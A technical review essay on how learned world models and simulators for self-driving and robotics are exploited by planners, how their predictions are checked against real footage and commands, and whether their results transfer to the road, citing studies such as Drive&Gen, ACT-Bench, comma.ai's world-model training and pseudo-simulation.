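### When a wider search gives a worse plan

Arumugam, Abel and colleagues (2018), in *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compare the problem to overfitting, in which a statistical model fits the quirks of its data. Suppose a planner may choose only from a set of policies $\Pi$ and picks the one that scores best in its model. Let $V(p)$ be the true value of policy $p$ and $\hat V(p)$ its value in the model. Then the value lost, compared with the best policy of all, is at most

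$$\underbrace{V(\text{best of all}) - V(\text{best in }\Pi)}_{\text{cost of a narrow search}} \;+\; \underbrace{2\max_{p\in\Pi}\big|V(p)-\hat V(p)\big|}_{\text{cost of model error}}$$

The factor of two arises because the model may both overrate the policy the planner picks and underrate the one it should have picked. Adding policies to the set can only lower the first term and raise the second, so beyond some point a wider search may do more harm than good.

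Arumugam and colleagues confirmed this in small random decision problems with ten states and two actions. They estimated a model from between 5 and 50 short trajectories, then restricted the planner by making it either give less weight to later rewards or plan as if some of its actions would be random. Both restrictions worked best at a moderate strength, and the best strength was lower when the model was estimated from more data.

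A similar pattern appears in driving. *Dreamer-SAC* (2026) trains driving policies partly on short rollouts from a world model, and reports that performance first rises and then falls as the rollouts get longer. Short rollouts are reasonable for training but less useful for safety tests. In the earlier braking example, a car travelling at 20 m/s needed more than four seconds to react and stop, so a one-second rollout would end long before any collision.

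Lutter, Hasenclever and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Dynamics Models for Model Predictive Agents*, measured exploitation directly. They trained models of five simulated systems, including a walking figure, a humanoid and a cup with a ball on a string. A planner used each model to choose actions, and they compared the predicted reward with the reward obtained. When the planner used the true simulator instead, the predicted reward was rarely too high. With the learned models it often was, and for the humanoid it was too high at almost every step. In one plan, the humanoid floated in mid-air.

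The ball and cup example is more relevant to a collision test. The model predicted collisions between the ball and cup correctly on ordinary trajectories, but the planner found a sequence of actions that passed the ball through the bottom of the cup. A tester who checked the model only on recorded movements would have missed this error. Lutter and colleagues conclude that exploitation is most likely near abrupt changes such as contact. In a driving simulator, the equivalent would be a manoeuvre that lets the ego vehicle pass through the corner of a lorry, even though every recorded type of collision looks right.

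Average prediction error was also a poor guide to which model to use. When Lutter and colleagues trained models to predict further ahead, the error kept falling, but beyond a point the planner's reward fell too. However, except for the humanoid, the most common gap between expected and obtained reward was zero, and the planners did nearly as well as with the true simulator. Exploitation took the form of occasional large mistakes, which still matter in driving because a single one could be a crash.

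*How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ibarz, Tan and colleagues, 2020) reports that real robot arms performed inconsistently when they planned with a learned video model, because the planner exploited inaccuracies in the model and in the reward.

### Driving models that don't foresee the crash

The ReSim experiments showed that models trained only on careful driving already tend to predict safe outcomes, whereas the opening example assumed that errors average zero. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026), from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, tested this with two existing models, Vista and GEM, on dashcam videos that all ended in real collisions. Given the start of each video, the models often generated a continuation without a collision.

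A planner that relies on such a model will tend to choose the dangerous path. The Wisconsin researchers score each generated future with

$$R = S \cdot \frac{w_T\,\text{TTC} + w_P\,P + w_C\,C}{w_T + w_P + w_C}$$

where $S$ is a safety factor that drops when the video shows a collision, TTC reflects how long the car keeps a safe clearance, $P$ is progress, $C$ is comfort, and the $w$ terms are weights. All of the scores lie between 0 and 1. Suppose the weights are equal, a fast path would cause a crash, and a cautious path would score 0.6 for progress and 1 for everything else. If the model generates the crash and $S$ falls to 0.2, the fast path scores at most 0.2 and the cautious one 0.87. If the model leaves out the crash, the fast path scores 1 and wins.

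The researchers therefore trained a new model on 7,700 clips of routine driving and 7,939 clips from a collection of accident videos, 6,194 of which show a crash. They also gave extra weight to the parts of the image that contain other road users. They report that their model predicts collisions better than existing models do, with a low rate of false collisions in routine driving. In 200 difficult scenes from NAVSIM where only one of two driving policies succeeds, their model picked the better path more reliably than Vista did.

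They also recorded a pedestrian dummy on a cart crossing in front of a research van, and had the model choose between paths based on the van's camera images. A person drove the van, so the test covered the model's choices but not a car carrying them out. About 40% of the original training clips show a crash, far more than in ordinary traffic, so the model may overestimate how often a close call ends in a crash. For a planner, overestimating crashes is safer than underestimating them, but a tester can't use the model's crash frequencies as real-world rates.

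Robot world models vary widely in how optimistic they are. *MiraBench* (2026) tested this by altering a scene or instruction so that the robot's task should fail, then checking whether the model still showed success. One model showed success in 60% of its clips, another in 38% and a third in none, with about 30 clips per model. Optimism is therefore avoidable in learned models, but a developer has to check for it.

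Other developers train policies inside a world model. *DreamerAD* (2026) describes a policy that learned this way by trial and error and scored 87.7 on the second version of NAVSIM, the best result at the time. A score from a separate benchmark is better evidence than the reward inside the training model, because errors in that model don't automatically raise the benchmark score. The benchmark is still simulated, however, and *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, warns that a world model that improves planning scores may not be a faithful simulator.

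### A policy that reads the simulator's smears

The clearest case of simulator exploitation in driving software that people use on the road comes from comma.ai. Its driver-assistance system, openpilot, steers production cars under a driver's supervision. *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (Goff, Hogan et al., 2025) describes how the company trained steering policies in two kinds of simulator.

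The older, reprojective simulator uses a recorded image and an estimate of the distance to everything in it to redraw the scene from a slightly different position. The redrawn images contain smears and gaps that get worse as the simulated car gets further from the recorded one, so the simulator is usually limited to shifts of less than four metres.

The smears also give the policy a shortcut when it is learning to steer back to a sensible position in its lane. They vary with how far and in which direction the car has moved from the recorded path, so the policy can use them to work out the right correction without looking at the lane markings. Goff and colleagues call this cheating or shortcut learning. Real roads have no such smears, so a policy that relied on them would lose its cue.

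Their countermeasure limits how much the policy can know about each image. One network turns the camera images into a set of numbers, and a second network uses those numbers to steer. During training, they add random noise to the numbers so that only about 700 bits of information get through, roughly as much as 88 characters of text. A number with signal-to-noise ratio SNR can carry at most

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(1+\text{SNR}) \text{ bits}$$

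so one whose signal is three times as strong as its noise carries one bit. The idea is that lane positions and the car ahead will use up the available space, leaving little for smears. But the information needed for cheating is tiny. The sideways shift to the nearest ten centimetres, within four metres either way, takes only six or seven bits. The limit discourages the shortcut without ruling it out, and Goff and colleagues don't compare policies trained with and without it.

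Goff and colleagues' newer simulator is a learned world model trained on up to 400,000 one-minute recordings. They give it the recorded scene from a few seconds ahead, and it generates images that lead there, along with the steering that the policy should imitate. This teaches the policy to recover from mistakes, because every rollout heads back towards what the human driver did. For the same reason, such a model would be poorly suited to testing safety. In one of their examples, a traffic light turns green because the recorded future requires it.

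The world model also makes mistakes look smaller than they are. In 1,500 rollouts with a commanded sideways drift of half a metre, the generated images showed the car drifting by less than that. A lane-keeping test that measured the margin from these images would overestimate it.

For testing, they therefore used MetaDrive, a hand-built simulator, along with recorded drives and real ones:

| | Trained on recordings only | Trained in the reprojective simulator | Trained in the world model |
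|---|---|---|---|
| Returned to a good lane position (MetaDrive) | 5 of 24 | 24 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Completed the lane change (MetaDrive) | 8 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Average path error on recordings | 0.361 | 0.369 | 0.394 |
| Share of driving time in use on the road | – | 27.6% | 29.9% |
| Share of distance in use on the road | – | 48.1% | 52.5% |

MetaDrive's images don't contain the reprojective simulator's smears, so the middle column is good evidence that the policy can steer without them, at least on MetaDrive's simple roads. The table also shows that a developer who picked the policy with the smallest error on recordings would have chosen the one that failed 31 of the 44 closed-loop tests.

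The road figures cover about 87,000 trips by a group of 500 users over roughly two months. They show that people found both policies usable, but they don't measure safety. A driver supervised throughout, and a conventional system with radar controlled the speed. comma.ai's companion post, also titled *Learning to Drive from a World Model*, reports that the company later shipped the work in openpilot 0.10.

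### When the search looks for failures

A search for failures, such as adaptive stress testing, has the opposite bias because it selects errors that make a scenario look more dangerous than it is. If 100 scenarios have the same true clearance and the errors are those of the opening example, the scenario that looks most dangerous will appear to have about 1.25 metres less clearance than it does. The search will therefore return false alarms, and the worst of them will look more serious the longer it runs.

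In a study of lane-keeping software, Sorokin and colleagues measured how common these false alarms are. They called a failure valid if it occurred in all three of their simulators. When the search used a single simulator, 47% of the failures it found were valid, so more than half depended on the simulator. Their method, MultiSim, searches for roads on which the software fails in two simulators at once, and 70% of the failures it found were valid. An earlier method, which searches separately in two simulators and then combines the results, reached 65%.

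The advantage over that earlier method is small as a percentage, but MultiSim also found up to 3.4 times as many valid failures on average. Another version used a classifier trained to predict which roads the simulators would disagree on, so that the search could skip them, and it found its first valid failure sooner. 30% of MultiSim's failures didn't occur in all three simulators. The simulators are also hand-built, and a failure that occurs in all of them may still not happen on a real road.

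Counting a failure only when the simulators agree on it can discard real defects. To reduce false passes, a tester should investigate a failure in any simulator. If two simulators each miss 10% of violations independently, only 1% of violations will be missed by both. The second simulator adds nothing if it misses the same violations as the first.

### Penalising uncertainty and averaging models

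In their survey of embodied intelligence, Wang and colleagues list several ways to control exploitation, including uncertainty estimates, short rollouts and regular contact with real experience. An uncertainty penalty lowers a plan's predicted score when that prediction is uncertain. In the example with 90 familiar paths and ten unusual ones, subtracting two standard deviations of error from each prediction cuts the chance of picking an unusual path from more than 99% to about 20%.

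Penalising uncertain paths works only if the model's error estimates are higher where its predictions are less reliable. If it estimates an error of 0.1 metres for unusual paths as well as familiar ones, every path receives the same penalty and the planner's choice doesn't change. A penalty is also of limited use in a test, because the tester has to judge what the policy did and can't move it to a more familiar path. The tester can only use high uncertainty to mark the verdict as unreliable.

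Developers usually estimate uncertainty with an ensemble, which is a group of models trained to do the same job. Where the models disagree, at least some of them must be wrong. They can also average the predictions. If $K$ models each have errors with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the errors of any two have correlation $\rho$, the average has a standard deviation of

$$\sigma\sqrt{\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{K}}$$

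With five models whose errors are independent, the overestimate in the opening example falls from 1.25 to 0.56 metres. If the models' errors have a correlation of 0.6, it falls only to 1.03 metres, and even an unlimited number of models would leave it at 0.97 metres.

The errors of the models in an ensemble are likely to be highly correlated, because the models typically learn from the same recordings. For example, if no recording shows a car braking late on ice, all the models may wrongly predict that it stops in time. In Lutter and colleagues' experiments, the models differed only in their random starting values and the order and grouping of the training data. Ensembles doubled the reward for the ball and cup and raised it by up to 20% for most other bodies, but using more than five models added little. The planner still exploited the models, and Lutter and colleagues conclude that ensembles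 are not enough to prevent this.

### Retraining and separate test simulators

Another defence is to retrain the world model on recordings of what really happens when the policy drives. Dreamer-SAC does this continuously. The new data covers the actions that this policy takes, including any that exploited the old model, so retraining corrects the errors that matter most.

The correction may not last, however. Once a developer optimises the policy against the updated model, the policy can learn to exploit other errors, and somebody has to collect data again. This also means driving an unproven policy on real roads. A safety driver will take over before most dangerous moments turn into crashes, so the new recordings will again contain few crashes, the outcome most needed to train the model.

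Testing in a different simulator from the one used for training gets at the problem more directly. Suppose a planner picks the best of 100 paths in one simulator, and a tester then scores that path in another whose errors are equally large. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the two simulators' errors, the expected overestimate in the second is

$$\rho \times 1.25 \text{ metres}$$

If the two simulators' errors are independent, the second may still misjudge this path, but it is as likely to underrate it as to overrate it, and its expected overestimate is zero. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the second simulator still overrates the path by a metre on average, and its result looks like independent confirmation.

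Two learned simulators with different designs and from different companies may still share errors if both learned from the same public driving data or from recordings that all end safely. The planner can share these errors too. In the SimNet experiment, the planner and the simulated drivers had both learned to wait for others to move first. comma.ai uses MetaDrive, a hand-built simulator that avoids errors from training recordings but has errors of its own.

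A separate simulator also loses its independence if developers keep using it. If they test 20 versions in it and release the one with the best result, they have selected for software that benefits from its errors too. They can avoid this by holding some tests back until the final version is ready, but once they change the software in response to a failure, those tests have become part of the selection.

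## How is a learned simulator itself checked?

A separate test simulator protects against model exploitation only if its predictions are sound. Before using it to judge any policy, a developer can check many of these predictions by comparing the simulator's rollouts with recordings of real drives and with the commands it received.

### Comparing generated video with real footage

Most papers on generative driving models report the Fréchet Video Distance (FVD). A network trained to recognise actions in video turns each clip, real or generated, into a list of numbers called features. The developer then compares the features of the two sets of clips:

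$$\text{FVD} = \lVert \mu_r-\mu_g\rVert^2 + \operatorname{Tr}\!\big(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\big)$$

$\mu_r$ and $\mu_g$ are the average features of the real and generated clips, $\Sigma_r$ and $\Sigma_g$ are matrices that describe how the features vary, and $\operatorname{Tr}$ is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. A lower distance is better. With only one feature, the distance is the squared difference between the averages plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. If the real clips average 5 with a standard deviation of 2, and the generated clips average 6 with a standard deviation of 1, the distance is 2.

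FVD compares whole sets of clips, so it doesn't measure whether each video matches its command. A model that turned left when told to turn right, and right when told to turn left, could still get an excellent score.

*Drive&Gen* (Wang, Yang et al., 2025), a study supported by Waymo, demonstrated this with a video model that receives the positions of surrounding road users as boxes. Without the boxes, the model put the cars in very different places, but the FVD barely changed, from 39.89 to 38.97. When the model was instead asked for the same scenes at night, the FVD rose to 493.37, although the videos looked about as realistic as before. Night driving was rare in the recordings used for comparison, and FVD penalises that difference as if it were a fault in the images.

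FVD figures from different studies are also hard to compare, because they depend on which clips are used and how many. *A Comprehensive Survey on World Models for Embodied AI* (2025) lists Vista's FVD as 89.4, while three figures from 2026 for the same model range from 151.3 to 675.7.

### Comparing simulated traffic with recorded traffic

Displacement error is the distance between where a road user is in the simulation and where it should be. Averaged over $T$ moments, it is

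$$\text{ADE} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert \tau_t^{\text{sim}}-\tau_t^{\text{ref}}\rVert$$

where $\tau_t^{\text{sim}}$ is the simulated position at moment $t$ and $\tau_t^{\text{ref}}$ is the reference position. The measure ignores direction, so a car that drifts half a metre towards a cyclist scores the same as one that drifts half a metre away. If the reference is a recording, the measure also penalises a simulated driver for doing something that a real driver might well have done.

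Developers of traffic models often let the model try several times and score only the attempt closest to what actually happened. This allows for different futures, but the other attempts can be absurd without affecting the score. *Multiverse Transformer* (2023), which describes the winner of the first Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, notes that the entry with the smallest closest-attempt error was less realistic than others by the challenge's measure.

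*The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (Montali, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) measures realism by how well a model matches the full range of human behaviour. Each model gets one second of recorded history and generates 32 rollouts of eight seconds (*UniMM*, 2025). The scoring program uses the rollouts to estimate a probability distribution, then finds the probability of the recorded future under it. Suppose a car approaching a junction brakes in 24 rollouts and drives on in eight. If the real driver drove on, the model gave that outcome a probability of about 25%. A model whose car braked in all 32 rollouts would score close to zero in this case.

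The program does this for nine measurements in three groups:

- **Motion:** speed, acceleration, rate of turning, and how quickly that rate changes
- **Interaction:** collisions, distance to the nearest object, and time to collision
- **Road:** distance to the road edge, and whether the road user leaves the road

For a measurement taken at every step, the score is the geometric mean of the probabilities, and the overall score is a weighted average:

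$$m_j = \exp\Big(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln \hat p_j(x_{j,t})\Big), \qquad \text{score}=\sum_{j=1}^{9} w_j\,m_j$$

where $x_{j,t}$ is the recorded value of measurement $j$, $\hat p_j$ is the distribution estimated from the rollouts, and the weights $w_j$ add up to 1. Collisions carry extra weight because of their importance for safety, according to *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026).

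AutoWorld's 0.7865 is the highest of the recent scores that Pourkeshavarz and colleagues list. *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025) reports that SUMO, a traffic simulator with hand-written rules, scored 0.653 on the 2024 test set. The gap between SUMO and the best learned model on the list is therefore about 0.13.

A higher realism score doesn't guarantee safer or more competent drivers. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) compares policies trained by self-play (driving among copies of themselves) with SMART, which was trained on 52 days of human driving. SMART scored highest on realism, at 0.755 against 0.725 for the best self-play policies, but it collided more and completed fewer of its tasks.

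The score is also a poor measure of how well a simulator reproduces rare events. If 1% of drivers would pull out in some situation, a perfect model has only a 28% chance of showing this at least once in 32 rollouts. Since the recordings contain hardly any collisions, a simulator whose drivers never collide, even in situations where real drivers sometimes would, gets almost full marks for collisions. The recordings also can't show how people would have reacted if the ego vehicle had driven differently.

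### Checking whether the simulated car follows commands

A tester can check the generated video against the policy's commands even when there is no recording of the manoeuvre. If the policy steers left, the tester can measure whether the car in the video moves left.

*ACT-Bench* (Arai, Ishihara and colleagues, 2024), from the Japanese company Turing, is an open test for this. It contains 2,286 pairs, each matching a short clip from nuScenes, a public collection of drives in Boston and Singapore, with a path for the car to follow, such as curving left or stopping. A world model continues each clip along the given path. A second network, ACT-Estimator, then classifies the manoeuvre in the generated video and estimates the car's path.

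Vista performed the commanded manoeuvre in 30.72% of cases, and Terra, a model that Arai and colleagues trained themselves, did so in 44.11%. Part of this difference may arise because Terra accepts a new command for every image, while Vista accepts only one for every 22 images.

ACT-Estimator recognised the manoeuvre in 94% of real clips, and its paths were off by 0.81 metres on average. DROID-SLAM, an established program for recovering a camera's path from video, was off by 7.52 metres on the same kind of clips, so the choice of measuring tool matters a lot. ACT-Estimator had the advantage of being trained on nuScenes clips, and its accuracy on real clips doesn't show how accurate it is on generated video full of smears.

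Arai and colleagues also removed clips in which something ahead could affect the manoeuvre. This makes the test fairer but leaves out the situations that matter most for collisions. In one such situation, they told the ego vehicle to slow down and stop behind another car, and the car in front stopped too. They call this serious fault causal misalignment. Drivers in recordings often stop because the car ahead has stopped, and a model can learn that the two go together without learning which causes which.

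For a safety test, the reverse case would be worse. Suppose the car ahead ought to brake, but the policy fails to detect this and keeps its speed. If the model has learned that cars ahead keep moving whenever the ego vehicle does, the car ahead keeps going and the policy passes the test. A score for following commands would not reveal the problem, because the ego vehicle follows its commands perfectly in that rollout.

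Zhou, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *DrivingGen*, tested 14 video models on 400 scenes and measured several things at once, including whether other road users vanish for no reason. In the half of the scenes that came with a path to follow, four of the models scored as follows:

| Model | FVD (lower is better) | Path error (lower is better) | Videos in which nobody vanished abnormally |
|---|---|---|---|
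| Wan2.2 (general video) | 194.4 | 27.4 | 90.3% |
| Kling 2.1 (general video) | 320.5 | 30.0 | 97.1% |
| Vista (driving) | 392.8 | 19.7 | 86.8% |
| VaViM (driving) | 1222 | 41.9 | 97.3% |

Wan2.2 had the best FVD of the 14 models, and Vista had the smallest path error. The path error comparison isn't quite fair to the general models, because the path was an optional input and a model that accepts only images and text has to guess it. Road users vanished abnormally in about one in eight of Vista's videos, which is worrying in a simulator because driving software can pass a test it should have failed if a pedestrian vanishes.

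VaViM has the best score for keeping road users in view, but it has the largest path error and the worst scores for realistic motion, which include a penalty for barely moving. Its videos may lose few road users because little changes in them.

Poor video can also make the car's path hard to measure. When Zhou and colleagues' program lost track of the path, it assumed that the car had continued at the same speed, with some random wobble. Leaving out such videos would have made the worst models look better, but including them means that a large path error may come from a car that ignored its command or from images too poor to measure. The test was also open-loop, because no policy reacted to the videos as the models generated them.

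### Showing the same planner real and generated video

An image fault matters only if it changes what the driving software does. In the Drive&Gen study, Wang and colleagues tested this directly with what they call the Behavior Permutation Test. For each recorded scene, it works as follows:

1. The planner watches the real video ten times and produces ten planned paths, which differ because it chooses partly at random.
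2. It watches a generated video of the same scene ten times and produces ten more.
3. A program measures the distance between the two groups, using each path's distance to the nearest path in the other group.
4. The program shuffles all 20 paths into two random groups and measures again, 1,000 times.
5. If fewer than 5% of the shuffled distances exceed the original one, the planner responded differently to the generated video, and the scene fails.

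Even a perfect simulator would pass in only about 95% of scenes, because 5% would fail by chance. The world model passed in 69.62%, and in 55.28% without the boxes for other road users, so this test detected the fault that FVD had missed. But 55% is high for videos with the cars in the wrong places. In many of those scenes the other cars probably made no difference to the plan, and ten paths on each side may be too few to detect a small change. A pass therefore means that the test found no difference, but there may still be one.

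The test also stops at the plan. Nobody carries it out, so errors that build up over a closed-loop rollout never appear.

### Why the usual order of trust is reversed

In an ordinary simulated test, the tester trusts the simulator and doubts the driving policy. Oefinger and colleagues argue that a generative world model reverses this, because the simulator is itself a learned system that nobody has verified. Engineers can check a hand-built simulator one part at a time, for example by comparing its brake model with a real braking test. A generative model has no separate brake model to check, and there are no recordings of the futures it produces.

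They call this gap between simulation and reality immeasurable, which seems too strong to me. A developer can stage some manoeuvres on a test track and compare the results with the model's predictions, and their own proposal requires checks of this kind. Sorokin and colleagues' experiments showed that hand-built simulators also get verdicts wrong. But a correct prediction for one manoeuvre is weaker evidence about the next when no known formula connects them. The problem is also smaller for reconstruction simulators, because a developer can compare the rendered images with the original recording.

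Oefinger and colleagues propose five levels, from L0 to L4. A simulator has to satisfy each level before it can claim the next.

| Level | What the developer may claim | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| L0: generation quality | The world looks plausible; its verdicts carry no weight | Scores for image quality and consistency over time |
| L1: action-robust | Different actions lead to correspondingly different rollouts | Rollouts that vary systematically with the commands |
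| L2: envelope-declared | Verdicts are valid within stated conditions and up to a stated rollout length | Reactions checked against real behaviour, limited drift, and a way to detect and refuse inputs from outside the envelope |
| L3: failure-attributable | Developers can trace failures to the simulator or the policy | Typical signs of failure outside the envelope, and a procedure for separating the two causes |
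| L4: verdict-transfer-validated | Within the envelope, good results in simulation predict good results on the road | A measured correlation between simulated and real outcomes |

FVD belongs to L0 and ACT-Bench to L1. A verdict has no value as evidence below L2. An engineer chooses the limits of a hand-built simulator, but the limits of a learned one depend on its training data, so its developer has to find them statistically. Oefinger and colleagues say there is no general method yet for detecting when a test leaves those limits.

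The levels come from reasoning and from analogy with existing practice for simulators, and the paper proposing them acknowledges that nobody has shown that they are sufficient or in the right order. A developer could, for instance, measure the L4 correlation without a procedure for L3. Wayve makes an L4 claim when it says that GAIA-3's results closely match results on the road, but it has not published figures for the lower levels.

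### Vista against Epona

Oefinger and colleagues tried out the lower levels by running Vista and Epona on 400 nuScenes clips, 50 for each of eight manoeuvres. They judged the results with ACT-Estimator, after confirming that it reproduced the published score for Vista.

| Level | Measurement | Vista | Epona |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | FVD (lower is better) | 151.3 | 159.4 |
| L0 | FVD variant more sensitive to motion (lower is better) | 51.6 | 86.1 |
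| L0 | Distance between generated and real sets of paths (lower is better) | 2.72 | 2.59 |
| L1 | Share of commanded manoeuvres performed | 0.33 | 0.54 |
| L1 | Average position error | 4.56 m | 2.35 m |
| L1 | Final position within 3 m of the command | 8% | 28% |
| L2 | Longest rollout with an average error of at most 1.8 m | 1.6 s | 3.2 s |

Vista's videos score better on both visual metrics, but Epona follows commands better on every measure. A developer who chose by FVD would have picked Vista, the wrong one for testing a policy. The difference in FVD is only about 5%, but the difference in manoeuvres is about six times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

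Both models pass L1, which only requires them to match commands more often than chance, which is one time in eight. The threshold is low enough that Vista passes despite getting two manoeuvres in three wrong. Epona was almost perfect on curves and at constant speed, but both models did badly at starting and stopping, and most tests of collision avoidance depend on stopping.

Oefinger and colleagues chose the limit of 1.8 metres, half the width of an American traffic lane, so that the car would remain in its lane. But the limit applies to the average error, so a rollout can meet it even if the car leaves its lane. If the error grows steadily from zero, its average is half its final value, and a rollout with an average error of 1.8 metres ends with the car about 3.6 metres out of place. Some of that error is along the lane rather than across it, but a car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of such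 a lane has only 0.9 metres to spare on each side. A stricter limit would give shorter times for both models, though Epona would probably still last longer, as it did when they tried a looser limit of 3 metres.

The experiment has other limits. It covers only two models, which differ in design, training data and size, so it can't show why their rankings reversed or how often this happens. The scores for following commands depend on ACT-Estimator, whose paths were off by 0.77 metres even on real clips. Vista's videos came from the ACT-Bench release, while Oefinger and colleagues generated Epona's themselves with an adapter for the commands. Rollout length is the only part of L2 they measured. They compared the generated motion with the command, not with how a real car would have moved, and they had no way to refuse unfamiliar inputs, so neither model has reached the level at which its test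 results would count.

### Other assessments from 2026

*From Generation to Simulation* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reviews 200 papers on world models for driving, robots and games, and compares the models' abilities with those of a traditional simulator. It concludes that learned models can already replace a traditional simulator for interaction and control in some settings, but fall short in obeying physical laws, staying reproducible over long rollouts and reporting the state of the world.

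A test program needs to know where objects are and how fast they are moving to calculate a safety margin. A traditional simulator can report this for every object. Of the 163 papers that presented a working model, only six described a way to look up such information while the model runs. Some of the other systems might be able to provide it with extra work, since the count covers only what the papers describe.

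Wang and colleagues' survey of embodied intelligence uses three levels instead of five. A plausible model preserves the parts of the scene that matter for the task, a controllable one also predicts how actions change them, and an actionable one measurably improves some decision. The first two levels roughly correspond to L0 and L1, but the top levels differ. ReSim would count as actionable because it helped to choose between two policies' plans, yet it still often chose the plan that failed. It is easier for a simulator to improve decisions than to return verdicts that a safety case can rely on.

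*WorldLens* (Liang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) reports that generated driving worlds often look convincing but fail physically or behaviourally. Its benchmark rates world models on image generation, 3D reconstruction, action-following, usefulness for other tasks and human preference.

### Was it the simulator or the policy?

If the ego vehicle hits a cyclist in a rollout, the policy may have detected the cyclist but braked too late. Alternatively, the generated images may have omitted the cyclist until the last moment, or the policy may have braked in time but the simulated car failed to respond. Engineers should repair the policy only in the first case. In Cui and colleagues' study of TeraSim, more than half of the dangerous-looking events were artefacts.

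Some of these faults are easy to find. The tester can compare the commands with the car's motion, look for objects that vanish, and check whether any road user accelerated faster than is physically possible. If the simulator keeps a record of every object, the tester can also compare that record with the images the policy received.

If the scene comes from a recording, the tester can also show the policy the real footage and compare the results. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Model-Based Policy Adaptation for Closed-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, using three policies and scenes rebuilt by Gaussian splatting. In open loop, each policy predicted the car's motion about as accurately from the rebuilt images as from the real ones, so the rebuilt images added little error. In closed loop, the error of one policy, UniAD, grew much larger as it predicted further ahead.

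The policy's own mistakes building up could explain this, but so could the rebuilt images, which get worse once the car leaves the recorded route. There is no real footage from the new position to compare them with, so Lin and colleagues discarded rollouts that strayed too far when they generated training data. The comparison with real footage stops working at about the point where failures become likely, and it isn't possible at all for an invented scene.

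Rain raises the same difficulty. The Drive&Gen planner's average error after five seconds was 0.755 metres on real video, 0.859 metres on generated video of the same scenes, and 0.874 metres when the generated video showed rain. The first increase comes from the generated images, because nothing else changed. The second could mean that the planner drives worse in rain or that the model generates rain badly. Telling these apart would require recordings of the same traffic in dry and wet weather.

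Real failure data supplies cases in which the right answer is known. If a policy failed on the road but passes in a simulation that starts from the same situation, the simulator is at fault. Without such cases, a tester can sort failures into simulator faults and policy faults but can't tell how often the sorting is wrong. A tester who looks only at simulated failures also misses every false pass.

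Oefinger and colleagues suggest checking a simulator against records of disengagements, when a safety driver or the system itself ends automated driving, and of other critical moments. These records are scarce and differ between kinds of robot. If a simulator reproduces 35 of a company's 50 real failures, it misses 30% of them, but with so few cases the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 17% to 43%. When a safety driver intervenes, someone also has to estimate, possibly with another simulator, whether the car would otherwise have crashed.

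### Good enough for a stated use

Developers can reply that no simulator is right about everything, or needs to be. In safety-critical simulation, engineers already aim to show that a simulator is accurate enough for a declared purpose, not to make it as realistic as possible. Oefinger and colleagues base their levels on this principle.

Different tests need different things from a simulator, which makes checking it more manageable. A test of whether cameras detect a pedestrian in the rain needs accurate images but may not need traffic that reacts. Testing a planner that receives positions on a map requires no images. If an ordinary vehicle model moves the car, as in AlpaSim, the video model doesn't have to learn how steering works.

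The stated use also determines how accurate the simulator must be. In the earlier braking example, a car travelling at 20 m/s needed 4.3 seconds to react and stop, longer than either Vista or Epona stayed within the 1.8-metre limit. At 5 m/s, with the same reaction time and braking, it would need only 1.8 seconds, within Epona's 3.2 seconds. But Epona often fails to follow a command to stop, and an average error of 1.8 metres is too large for checking a one-metre gap to a pedestrian. Neither model is good enough for that test, although both might be good enough to generate varied training images.

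A simulator's stated use has to include the policy's actions as well as the roads and the weather. If the next version of the policy brakes later, the developer has to check the simulator again for late braking, even though the simulator hasn't changed.

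## Do results in learned simulators match results on the road?

A simulator can do well on all of these checks and still pass policies that would fail on the road. To find out whether its results transfer, testers have to run the same policies in another simulator, on a closed test track or on a public road, and compare the outcomes. Comparisons between simulators are the easiest and can cover dozens of policies, but they don't measure how those policies perform on the road.

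### One simulator against another

Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, tried to get most of the benefit of a closed-loop test without rendering images while the test runs. Their method has four steps:

1. Before testing any planner, they use Gaussian splatting to render what the car's cameras would see from a range of positions around the point that the human driver reached after four seconds.
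2. The planner sees the real images from the start of the scene and plans four seconds of driving, and a simple simulator moves the car along that path.
3. The planner then makes a new plan from each of the rendered positions.
4. A program scores all the plans, giving the most weight to rendered positions close to where the planner's first plan ended.

If $s_1$ is the score of the first plan, $s_2^i$ the score of the plan from rendered position $i$, and $\hat w^i$ that position's share of the weight, the total is

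$$s = s_1 \sum_i \hat w^i s_2^i$$

A planner that scores 0.9 on its first plan and averages 0.8 in the second stage gets 0.72, the product of the two. The second stage tests whether the planner can recover from its own small deviations, which an ordinary open-loop test does not measure.

Cao and colleagues compared pseudo-simulation scores with closed-loop scores in nuPlan for 83 planners. Pearson's correlation is 1 when two sets of scores lie exactly on a rising straight line, and 0 when they have no linear relationship. It was 0.89 for pseudo-simulation and 0.83 for its first stage alone. The average distance from the human driver's path, a common open-loop measure, had almost no correlation with the closed-loop scores. Pseudo-simulation needs about 13 plans per scene, compared with 80 for the closed-loop test.

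The 83 planners vary widely in quality, and some only hold a constant speed or acceleration. This variation makes a high correlation easier to reach, but developers more often have to choose between two versions that are almost equally good. The two tests also share recorded scenes and rule-based traffic, so an error in how that traffic behaves can affect both without lowering the correlation.

The planners in this comparison received the exact positions of other road users, so the 0.89 was obtained without testing the rendered images. Cao and colleagues tested those separately with one camera-based planner, which scored 62.3 on real images and 61.0 on rendered images of the same views. It scored 44.2 on rendered views away from the human driver's path. They attribute most of this drop to the planner, because it recognised roads and vehicles almost as well in these images as in the other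 rendered ones. They do not claim that pseudo-simulation predicts performance on the road.

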